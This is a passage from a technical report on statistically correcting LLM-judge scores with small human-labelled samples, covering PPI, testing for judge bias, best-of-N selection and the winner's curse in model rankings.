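After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them. A researcher who also required a significant difference between two particular topics would have reported a false finding in 3.7% of the samples, the same rate as with the human labels alone. The corrected analysis was about as informative as 47 human labels per topic.

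Since the topics hardly differed, this experiment can't show how often the correction detects a real difference. A separate simulation gives some idea. In it, a judge that rewarded length scored two versions of a writing assistant, one of which wrote shorter and better feedback. The better version's true advantage was 1.5 points out of 25. Across 60 simulated evaluations with 15 labels per version, its average advantage was 0.24 points in the raw scores and 1.46 in the corrected ones. But the correction changed the verdict from a tie to an improvement in only about 63% of the evaluations, so 15 labels per version were often too few to detect the improvement.

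### Field tests

PRECISE, a version of PPI for search results, combines human labels for as few as 100 queries with an AI judge's scores on a much larger unlabelled set. An evaluator can check such a corrected estimate with an A/B test, a field test that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do.

A/B tests can show whether the version that human graders prefer also works better for users, which benchmarks can't. But A/B tests measure behaviour, such as clicks or purchases, while the human labels measure something else, such as whether a result is relevant to the query. If an A/B test disagrees with the corrected scores, the correction may have failed, or it may have recovered the human grades accurately and the grades may predict user behaviour poorly.

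Even if the method picks the winner, one test is weak evidence. Random guessing would pick the winner half the time, and it would take five correct predictions in a row to make guessing an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce such a run only about 3% of the time. A single test also gives little evidence about the value of correction unless the raw and corrected scores favoured different versions. It gives even less evidence about coverage, because a method whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time would still pass four tests out of five on average.

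### Where the results conflict

Rogan-Gladen's coverage was too high in the simulations by Chen and colleagues and far too low in most of Fiedler's comparisons on benchmark data. The results differ because Chen and colleagues used labels from the outputs they were evaluating, while Fiedler's failures came from applying human labels of Qwen's answers to Gemma. When Fiedler used separate labels for each model, all eight Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true lead, though some were more than 90 points wide.

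The sources also disagree about weak judges. Fiedler advises evaluators to distrust every estimate when J is very low, but in simulations by Chen and colleagues, tuned PPI kept its coverage even with a J of 0.2. Their results seem the better guide for an evaluator with enough random labels for each model, because a useless judge then does little harm beyond the expense of running it. Chen and colleagues describe the PPI approach as more reliable "often, though not always" for the same number of labels. One exception is the case described earlier, in which the share of good answers changes but the judge's error rates stay the same. Old labels then bias PPI estimates but not Rogan-Gladen estimates.

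The last conflict is that PPI had close to 95% coverage in Fiedler's own simulations, but most of its intervals missed the true lead in the biology results. Fiedler's eight comparisons can't settle this, because the two judges for each subject graded the same split of the questions, which leaves only four independent tests. But the answer key covers every question, so anyone with the data could draw a thousand new splits and count how often the intervals contain the true lead, without collecting new labels. If an unlucky split caused the misses, PPI's average estimate over the new splits should be close to the true lead.

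## Finding systematic judge error with a small labelled sample

Fiedler's tests had an answer key for every question, but most evaluators have only a few hundred human labels. PPI can use those labels to correct each model's average score even if nobody knows where the judge goes wrong. An evaluator may still want to know where it goes wrong in order to replace it, decide which outputs to label next, or find out whether labels for one model's outputs can be used for another's. A few hundred labels are enough to find large systematic errors but not most small ones.

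### A procedure for a few hundred labels

The evaluator first draws answers at random from each model separately. People then grade them without seeing the judge score or the model's name. Grading every model's answers to the same questions helps because shared errors then partly cancel. If the paired residuals have a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels per model give the same precision as 200 per model on separate questions.

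The next step is to compare the average residuals. For models A and B in the earlier example these are about +0.10 and −0.03, a gap of 13 points. The standard error of the gap, for separate questions, is:

√(residual variance for A / labels for A + residual variance for B / labels for B)

The evaluator should then count false passes (bad answers that the judge passes) separately from false failures (good answers that it fails). Suppose the judge wrongly passes 15 of one model's 100 answers and wrongly fails another 15, but makes no mistakes on a second model's answers. The average residual is zero for both models, although the judge is much less reliable on the first. Comparing either error rate between models is less precise because each rate uses only part of the sample. With 100 labels per model, people would find about 40 bad answers from A and 35 from B. If the judge passes 35% of A's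 bad answers and 20% of B's, a test would detect this 15-point difference only about a third of the time.

The evaluator can then regress the residuals on the model, the difficulty of the question, its topic and the length of the answer to see which features go with the errors. If A writes longer answers than B, and the gap between the models' residuals disappears once the regression includes length, the judge may be rewarding length rather than A itself. It is best to choose a few features in advance, because estimates from small groups are imprecise. With ten labels on a topic, the standard error of the average residual is about 13 points.

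Plotting residuals against the judge score can be misleading. In pass/fail grading, only passed answers can have a residual of +1 and only failed answers a residual of −1, so the residuals rise with the judge score for any imperfect judge, even an unbiased one. Comparing models at the same judge score is more useful. People would approve 80% of the answers from model A that the judge passes, but 89% of those from model B, so a pass is weaker evidence that people would approve the answer when A wrote it.

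An evaluator who tries many features and pairs of models will find some patterns by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 has to be significant at the 0.25% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the patterns reported.

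Corrections of this kind can't account for patterns that the evaluator thought of only after looking at the data, so it is worth holding back some labels, perhaps half, and using them once to test the most important pattern. Labels that were used to choose the judge or reword its prompt are not suitable for this test.

### What the test can detect

A test has 80% power for a gap if it would detect a gap of that size in 80% of evaluations. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest gap that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors. If the residual variance is 0.17 for both models, as it roughly is for A and B, 100 labels per model give a standard error of √(0.17/100 + 0.17/100) = 0.058. The smallest gap is therefore 2.8 × 0.058 = 0.16, or 16 points.

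| Labels per model | Standard error (points) | Gap found with 80% power (points) | Chance of detecting a 13-point gap | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.2 | 23.1 | 35% | 9% |
| 100 | 5.8 | 16.3 | 61% | 14% |
| 200 | 4.1 | 11.6 | 88% | 23% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 7.3 | over 99% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5.2 | over 99% | 77% |

A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the detectable gap at 100 labels from 16 points to about 23. Holding back half of the labels and testing a single pattern on that half also raises it to about 23.

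Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the judge treats two models alike. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the judge is equally likely to favour one model by ten points or to favour neither. With 100 labels per model, the test would miss the ten-point gap 60% of the time. A pass would therefore lower the probability of the gap only from 50% to 39%.

Reporting the confidence interval for the gap is more informative than reporting that the test found nothing. With 100 labels per model, even a measured gap of zero has an interval of about 11 points on either side. The evaluator would need at least 520 labels per model to bring the whole interval within five points of zero.

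### Why more judge comparisons can't replace labels

Judge verdicts are cheap, so it is tempting to collect thousands more of them and estimate the bias statistically. A common approach is to fit a model of the judge's pairwise choices that includes a trait such as length. Let q be an answer's quality, x its value on the trait (1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one), c the judge's bias towards the trait, and κ its preference for whichever answer comes first. Then:

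log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = (q of a − q of b) + c × (x of a − x of b) + κ

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that verdicts can't separate c from quality. For any number δ, replacing each q with q + δx and c with c − δ leaves every log-odds unchanged:

(q of a + δ × x of a) − (q of b + δ × x of b) + (c − δ)(x of a − x of b) = (q of a − q of b) + c(x of a − x of b)

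For example, if a terse answer has a quality of 3, an elaborate one has a quality of 2, and the judge adds 1 for elaboration, the judge will choose each answer half the time, apart from any effect of order. It would do the same if both answers had a quality of 3 and it had no bias. Repeating the comparison, or comparing both answers with others, doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same verdicts in every comparison.

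Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 pools of answers judged by four open-weight models, with 240 to 6,320 comparisons per pool. For each pool they tried a range of values of c, refitting the quality of every answer each time. In all 48 pools, the statistical model fitted the verdicts equally well for every value of c, so even the largest pools, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, gave no information about the bias. The researchers note that the mathematics is well known in psychometrics and claim only to have applied it to AI judges.

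The trait that biases a judge can be anything fixed about an answer, including whether the judge's own model family wrote it, so collecting more verdicts from that judge can't separate self-preference from real quality. Scores for single answers have the same problem, since judging more answers reduces the variance but not the bias.

### What can be recovered without labels

Verdicts do determine the sum q + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. They also determine κ, the effect of position, because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. Position effects varied widely among the 15 judges in the paper's main experiment. The estimate for DeepSeek-chat was −2.40, meaning it would choose the first of two otherwise equal answers only 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the first answer, with an estimate of +1.42.

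Removing the position effect doesn't remove other biases. In the main experiment, each pool had 30 short texts about the Moon, built from true and false statements so that the researchers knew each text's quality. Some texts also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. The judge's task was to find the five texts in each pool that contained only true statements. Five cheap judges favoured the padded texts, and on average their verdicts identified 61% of the five all-true texts. Asking for verdicts in both orders and taking the majority also gave 61%.

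An evaluator can measure a judge's bias towards a trait without human labels by showing the judge the same content in two styles. If both versions have the same quality, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the bias towards the trait, c, and the effect of order, κ. For example, a judge that prefers the elaborate version 73% of the time, after allowing for order, has a c of about 1 in log-odds.

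To test this, Xu and colleagues wrote each text in the 48 pools in a terse and an elaborate version. When the analysis treated the two versions as separate answers, the verdicts contained no information about the bias c. When it assumed both versions had the same quality, the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) varied across the range of c by 10.8 in the smallest pools and by 172.7 in the largest. A drop of about 2 rules out a value at the 95% level, so the same verdicts were now enough to estimate the bias well.

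This design works only if the change of style leaves quality unchanged. Xu and colleagues ensured this by adding clauses without content. Rewriting a real answer may introduce errors or make the answer clearer, so someone has to check a sample, as people did for Eiras and colleagues' rewritten harmful replies. The design also measures only biases related to features that the evaluator has thought of and can vary. It can't detect a judge's error about a hard mathematics problem, because both versions of a wrong answer would contain the same mistake.

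### When debiasing without labels makes scores worse

Software that fits the model above still returns a value for c because it includes a prior, a starting assumption that extreme values of quality and bias are unlikely. The verdicts contain no information about c, so the prior determines the answer. This amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to the trait, so if elaborate answers win more often, the software attributes most of the difference to bias.

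The assumption was correct for the Moon texts, because the researchers had assigned the padding independently of quality. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B identified 82% of the best five texts, up from 50%, and GPT-4o mini identified 76%, up from 56%. Most of the stronger judges already found all five. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse texts, the correction reduced the share from 93% to 87%.

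The correction lowered the scores on two collections of real outputs. In SummEval, longer summaries had higher human scores, so correcting for length also removed credit for real quality, and the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%. The paper gives the number of articles as 20 in one place and 100 in another, so the precision of this result is unclear. In Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the share of the best two identified fell from 58% to 52%. The reference ranking came from GPT-4, which also rewards detail, so the lower score doesn't prove that the corrected ranking was worse by human standards.

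In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the trait increased, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold. That threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the judge's bias and the number of answers. An evaluator can't measure the correlation without labels, and wouldn't know which threshold applied.

Xu and colleagues propose using a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. People, or a stronger judge, choose the better answer in a random set of pairs, and the evaluator applies the correction only if it agrees with those choices at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. The researchers tested this rule on 60 pools, drawing 100 sets of labelled pairs for each:

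| Labelled pairs | Applied where the trait was irrelevant to quality | Applied where the trait reflected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 times in 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | never |
| 20 | 49% | never |
| 40 | 59% | never |
| 60 | 51% | never |

The rule rarely did harm, but even with 40 labelled pairs it rejected 41% of justified corrections. There were also no failures in 60 pools, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

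With enough human labels, the correction can be fitted to them directly instead of relying on a prior. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human labels, in which some of the worse answers are deliberately attractive. In one subset of such pairs, GPT-4o mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while human labellers preferred it 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to human labels, raised the judge's agreement with humans on new pairs from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement barely changed.

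### Testing whether an old correction still holds

Labels on one model's answers can be reused for another model if the judge's average error is the same for both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes testing this for each new model. The evaluator first uses labels on a base model's answers to learn the average trusted label at each judge score, optionally allowing for answer length. The evaluator then converts the new model's judge scores into predicted labels and averages them. Finally, people label a small random sample of the new model's answers, and a t-test checks whether these labels differ from the predictions on average.

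For models A and B, the test has to detect a ten-point error. People would approve 55 of every 62 B answers that the judge passes and 10 of every 38 that it fails. The judge passes 70% of A's answers, so applying B's rates to A gives an estimated score of 0.70 × 55/62 + 0.30 × 10/38 = 70%, while A's true score is 60%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50–200 labels for each new model. If B's rates are known exactly, the test has a 45% chance of detecting the error with 50 labels, 74% with 100 and 96% with 200.

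An experiment with the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, and Llama 3.3 70B was the base system. The old correction passed the test for a second run of the base model, for the base model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system instructed to give unhelpful answers, whose score it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That system still ranked last despite the error.

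Confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, excluding the unhelpful system. Ranking improved less, from 91% of pairs of systems in the right order with raw scores to 94% with the correction that included answer length. These results measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people, so mistakes that the two OpenAI models share don't count as errors.

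The unhelpful system is also easy to judge. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a small public sample of the data, which included 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt with GPT-5 labels. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, gave both answers the same score in 23 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 pairs involved the unhelpful system. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on four of the eight untied pairs that did not involve it.

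Sood's figures also give a rough idea of how small an error the test can detect. GPT-5's labels had a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge scores, so a linear correction leaves a standard deviation of about 0.21. At 80% power, the test would detect an error of 0.08 with 50 labels and 0.04 with 200 labels. Landesberg and Narayan choose sample sizes to detect differences of 0.02 between systems, and detecting an error that small would take about 860 labels for each new system.

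The test did detect a moderate error on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 6.5 points even after the correction (p = 0.006). Errors in opposite directions can still cancel in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within each of ten score bands.

The correction may fail the test simply because the new model is better than the old one, even if the judge treats both models the same way. In a separate experiment on pairwise preferences, the two researchers varied the share of wins in the labelled sample while keeping it at about 51% in the test data. Their estimates were about 14 points off when the labelled share was 30% or 70%, while Rogan-Gladen remained almost unbiased, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

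Testing also uses up much of the saving from shared labels. Landesberg and Narayan report ranking the five systems with 99% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. They used GPT-5 labels on about 250 answers, 5% of the base system's total. That cost excludes testing the other four systems, which would take another 200–800 labels (50–200 per system).

As with Fiedler's check on J, an evaluator who has the labels for the test can use them to correct the new model's score directly. Adding the average difference to the predicted score is a form of PPI. Correcting only after a failed test leaves most small errors in place, because the test usually misses them. Always correcting adds noise, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 50 labels in the Arena data, so it should give a lower squared error if the old correction is off by more than about 0.03. When the test fails, Landesberg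 and Narayan prefer to learn a new correction from the new model's answers or not to report its score, because adding a constant fixes only the average.

### Choosing which items to label

Random samples can be unrepresentative by chance, as in Fiedler's biology test. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using other AI models to choose the sample. Their method draws 20 random sets of items and measures how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores in each set. It then selects the set where this correlation is closest to the correlation across all items. People label only that set, and the correlation between the judge's scores and their labels is used as the estimate for all items.

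Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation or agreement, this selection method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection, equivalent to using about a third fewer labels. The researchers deliberately accept possible bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. The method assumes that a set typical of how AI models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. This is doubtful for errors that AI models share, because the other models will agree with the judge on those items.

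The method also measures something different from an audit of judge bias. Two of its four measures are rank correlations, which don't change if the judge adds the same amount to every score. A judge could overrate all of one model's answers by ten points and still have a perfect rank correlation with human scores for those answers.

Another option is to label more of the answers on which two judges disagree, since one of them must be wrong if the grades are pass or fail. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of answers, and the evaluator's own judge is wrong on half of these and on 10% of the rest. On average, a random sample of 100 answers would contain 18 of its errors, while a sample of 50 disagreements and 50 agreements would contain 30, giving the evaluator more errors to study.

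But finding more errors hardly improves the estimate of bias. After weighting each group by its share of all answers, the standard error of the average residual falls only from 4.2 to 4.1 points. The best split, with 36 labels on disagreements, lowers it to 3.9. As in the example of rare harmful outputs, most of the labels should go to the larger group, here the answers on which the judges agree, because only people can find the mistakes that both judges make.

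## Why a corrected average does not correct single scores

PPI subtracts one number, the average residual, from a model's average judge score. An evaluator could subtract the same number from each score, but the scores would keep their order. If the judge gives two answers 8 and 7 and the average residual is 0.2, the corrected scores are 7.8 and 6.8. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest judge score, so this correction never changes which answer it keeps.

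Tuning doesn't help, because multiplying every score by a positive λ also preserves their order. More generally, Landesberg (2026) proves in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that any recalibration that keeps higher scores higher selects the same answer, though the system may break ties differently.

A correction can change which candidate is selected only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. Suppose a system chooses between one answer from model A and one from model B, and the judge's bias is +0.10 for A and −0.03 for B, as in the earlier example. If the judge passes both, subtracting each model's bias gives 0.90 and 1.03, so the system picks B's answer. This is the better choice because people would approve a larger share of B's passed answers than of A's. But if all the candidates come from A, every score falls by 0.10 and the choice stays the same.

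### A trait worth two points

Suppose a judge grades answers out of ten, and one answer in ten has a trait, such as a confident closing summary, that adds 2 points to the judge score and nothing to the quality. This raises the average score by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, a bias that PPI removes. But subtracting 0.2 from every score hardly improves the single scores. Answers with the trait are still 1.8 points too high, and all the others are now 0.2 points too low, so the mean squared error due to the trait falls only from 0.40 to 0.36.

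Best-of-N selection favours answers with the trait. Among 16 candidates, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Whether such an answer wins depends on how much the candidates differ in other ways. The figures in the table below come from numerical integration, assuming that quality and the random noise in the judge's scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 point and 0.75 points, and that the trait is unrelated to either.

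| Candidates (N) | At least one has the trait | Selected answer has the trait | Judge bias on selected answers | Bias left after subtracting 0.2 | True gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 26% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 81% | 51% | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 75% | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.42 |

With 16 candidates, the judge overrates the selected answers by 1.66 points on average, about eight times its bias on all answers. The trait accounts for 1.02 points of this. The rest comes from noise, because an answer is more likely to be selected if the judge happened to score it too high. The noise averages zero over all the answers, so its effect on the selected ones does not show up in the original labelled sample.

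Selecting from 16 candidates still raises quality by 1.13 points, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge and 1.41 for this judge if it ignored the trait. But the average judge score rises by 2.58 points, more than twice the true gain, and subtracting 0.2 from the averages before and after selection does not change that rise.

An evaluator who knew about the trait could subtract 2 points from only the answers that have it. This would change the selection, but it requires enough labels to find the trait and measure its effect, which may be more than are needed to estimate the average bias.

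### A test of best-of-four selection

Landesberg tested how well judges choose between real answers to the same prompt. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four candidate answers each. The answers came from every system in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment except the unhelpful one, with one answer per system. All four systems used Llama models. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100.

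The study compares the selected answers with reference labels between 0 and 1 that came with the data. These labels are probably not human grades, because Landesberg and Narayan's trusted labels for these systems came from GPT-5. The results therefore seem to show how well a judge reproduces a strong model's choices, which may differ from people's choices.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

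recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, versus an expected 25% from random choice. Yet the correlation between judge scores and reference labels across all answers was 0.47, which many evaluators might consider acceptable.

The overall correlation is misleading because it includes differences between prompts. If all four answers to a difficult prompt are poor and the judge gives them all low scores, the correlation rises, but the scores don't help the system choose between the answers. When Landesberg removed these differences by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels, the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance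 in reference labels.

Differences between prompts are useful for estimating an average because they help PPI adjust for a labelled sample that happens to have unusually easy prompts. A correlation of 0.47 would give a label-saving factor of up to 1.28. A judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for the average while being almost useless for choosing between answers.

In a simple case, the within-prompt correlation equals the recovery. Suppose that quality and judge scores are both normally distributed within each prompt, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation r. An answer with judge score s has an expected quality of r × s. If κ is the expected highest of N scores, the selected answer has an expected quality of r × κ, while a perfect judge would achieve κ, so the recovery is r for any N. Without the trait, r would be 0.8 for the judge in the example above,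 and its gain of 1.41 points is 80% of the 1.77 points a perfect judge would gain. With the trait, recovery falls to 64%.

The formula also fits five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
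| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation puts the judges in the right order but is 11 to 23 points higher than their recovery.

The choice of test answers can make a judge look much better. When the main experiment also included answers from the system told to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%. The judge was no better at comparing the other four answers. In normal use, the candidates often come from one model with the same instructions and may be even more alike than those four. A 24-prompt pilot of this case used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could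 be quite different.

Landesberg also tested recalibration on the five judges. Fitting a rising curve from judge scores to reference labels increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 points, as the mathematical result predicts. Adding answer length to the correction allowed it to reorder answers. This increased recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges agreed with the reference labels less often about which of two answers was better.

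### Ties and pairwise comparison

The judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. In 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the system had to choose between them at random.

More precise scores don't necessarily solve the problem. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer on a sample of 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging repeated scores can reduce random noise, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward the wrong answer.

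Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with an unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures. But on pairs that the judge had scored equally and where the reference labels favoured one answer, it chose the better answer in 78.5% of its non-tied verdicts. This suggests it could distinguish many of the answers to which it had given equal scores.

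This advantage did not carry over to best-of-four selection. When the judge compared every pair among four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, so the differences are uncertain. GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% with separate scores is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main experiment, where the paper names the same judge. The main result is therefore better evidence that a judge with a decent overall correlation can still select poorly than of how well GPT-5 selects answers.

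*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges do worse when choosing from more candidates. They were less accurate at identifying a research agent's verified output among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a judge has an 80% chance of ranking the verified output above each of five alternatives, and its errors are independent, it will rank that output first only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

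Selecting answers with a judge can still produce large gains. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model answered each question up to 40 times, and GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B chose the best answer. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. The candidates' average quality barely changed, so the improvement came from the selection. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers, which prevents the judge's random errors from inflating the result. But any preference it shares with the judges would still raise the measured gain.

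People can also make some of the choices themselves, but this only helps with the prompts they grade. Landesberg simulated this by letting the reference labels decide for a quarter of 500 prompts. Selecting the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest gave an average quality of 0.800, barely better than the 0.798 for random prompts, because the top scores were nearly always tied. Selecting those where the judge reported the widest confidence intervals gave 0.808. If the evaluator had known in advance where the judge's choice would lose the most quality, the average would have been 0.836.

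### Choosing the highest of several corrected scores

Selecting the model with the highest estimate causes a similar problem, even if PPI gives an unbiased estimate for every model. Suppose an evaluator tests 16 models that all have a true score of 60%. With 200 human labels per model, as in the first worked example, each estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest estimate will average 64.9% because of sampling error alone.

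Economists call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) traces the idea to work on auctions and managers' decisions. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If the models really differ, the winner's lead is partly real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. With independent errors, it simplifies to:

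average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of each estimate, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal values, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. If s is also 2.8 points, the winner's score is about 3.5 points too high on average. When s is much larger than e, the overstatement is small because the best model usually gets the highest estimate.

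Hu and Tang studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a fixed set of test items. In their preregistered experiments, when the set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than on items the system had not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These tasks had known answers, so the gap did not come from judge bias.

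Labelling new outputs after choosing the winner removes this bias. In the example with 16 equal models, 200 new human labels for the winner would give a PPI estimate of 60% on average, because the new sample is independent of the luck that made the model win. The new estimate would still have a standard error of 2.8 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the measured gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

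An evaluator who can't collect new labels can estimate the overstatement by resampling. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark and rerank the models. Each time, they measure how much the new winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average these differences, scale the result to the size of the full benchmark and subtract it from the leader's score.

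Across 14 benchmarks, the correction lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than this reduction. The researchers also chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and compared its scores on the two halves. On average across the benchmarks, the correction reduced the size of the mean gap from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The researchers warn that the method can overcorrect when true differences between models are about as large as the sampling noise.

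The adjustments were small on two benchmarks graded by AI judges, about 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.1 on WildBench. These benchmarks have 805 and 988 tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks has little effect. But the method treats the judge's verdicts as given. If the judge overrates the leading model by ten points, it does so in every resample, and the adjustment removes none of that error.

### Why splitting the data does not cure a biased judge

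A common way to avoid the winner's curse is to select on one part of the data and evaluate on another. This works only if the evaluation is unbiased. In the trait example with 16 candidates, suppose the judge grades each selected answer a second time with fresh noise. The noise that helped the answer win has no effect on the new score, so the bias falls from 1.66 points to 1.02. The remaining 1.02 points come from the trait, which adds 2 points every time the judge grades an answer that has it.

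Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the problem is more general. They study decisions such as which city to send a refugee to, where a predictive model estimates the outcome of each option and an algorithm chooses the best. If a predictive model also evaluates those choices, the bias is:

average over the chosen options of (predicted outcome − true expected outcome)

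Best-of-N selection uses an AI judge in the same way, with candidate answers as the options. The bias depends on the errors for the chosen options, so a model that is accurate on average can still give a badly inflated estimate. Training separate models to choose and evaluate doesn't solve this if both make the same systematic errors.

One of their examples has an option t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises steadily to a peak at, say, t = 0.9, then falls to zero at t = 1. A straight line through the origin fits most of this curve well, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 18% of the peak outcome. But the line keeps rising, so the algorithm chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 95% of the peak and the true outcome is zero. More data from the same range would produce the same line, so splitting the data would not reveal the error.

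Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, with data designed so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to assign another 1,000. A predictive model used to evaluate the assignments estimated gains of around 60%, all of them false. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gains for some types of model but not for others.

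Real outcomes for the chosen options solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues describe an augmented estimator that corrects predicted outcomes with weighted residuals from real outcomes, much as PPI corrects judge scores. As long as the evaluation data played no part in choosing the options and the evaluator knows each option's probability of appearing in the data, a poor predictive model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

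### Estimating the value of a selection rule

To measure how good the selected answers are, an evaluator has to run the whole selection process on a large set of prompts, then have people grade the selected answers for a random subset of those prompts. PPI then subtracts the average residual of the graded answers from the average judge score of all the selected answers.

If the average quality of all answers in the trait example is 5, the answers selected from 16 candidates have an average judge score of 7.8. The average residual in a labelled sample of selected answers will be about 1.7, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 6.1, the correct value. Subtracting the original bias of 0.2 instead would give 7.6.

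To measure the gain from selection, people can also grade one randomly chosen candidate for each of the same prompts, without knowing which answer the judge selected. Differences in prompt difficulty then cancel. With 200 prompts in the trait example, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.1 points. Calculating recovery takes more labels because people have to grade every candidate to find the best one.

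Existing labels on randomly chosen candidates are less useful. With 16 candidates per prompt, only about one label in 16 will belong to the selected answer, so an evaluator would need about 3,200 labels to get 200 for selected answers. Bastani and colleagues faced the same difficulty with 43 locations. Their estimate from real outcomes alone was unbiased but too noisy to be useful, because few refugees in the data had gone to the location the algorithm chose for them.

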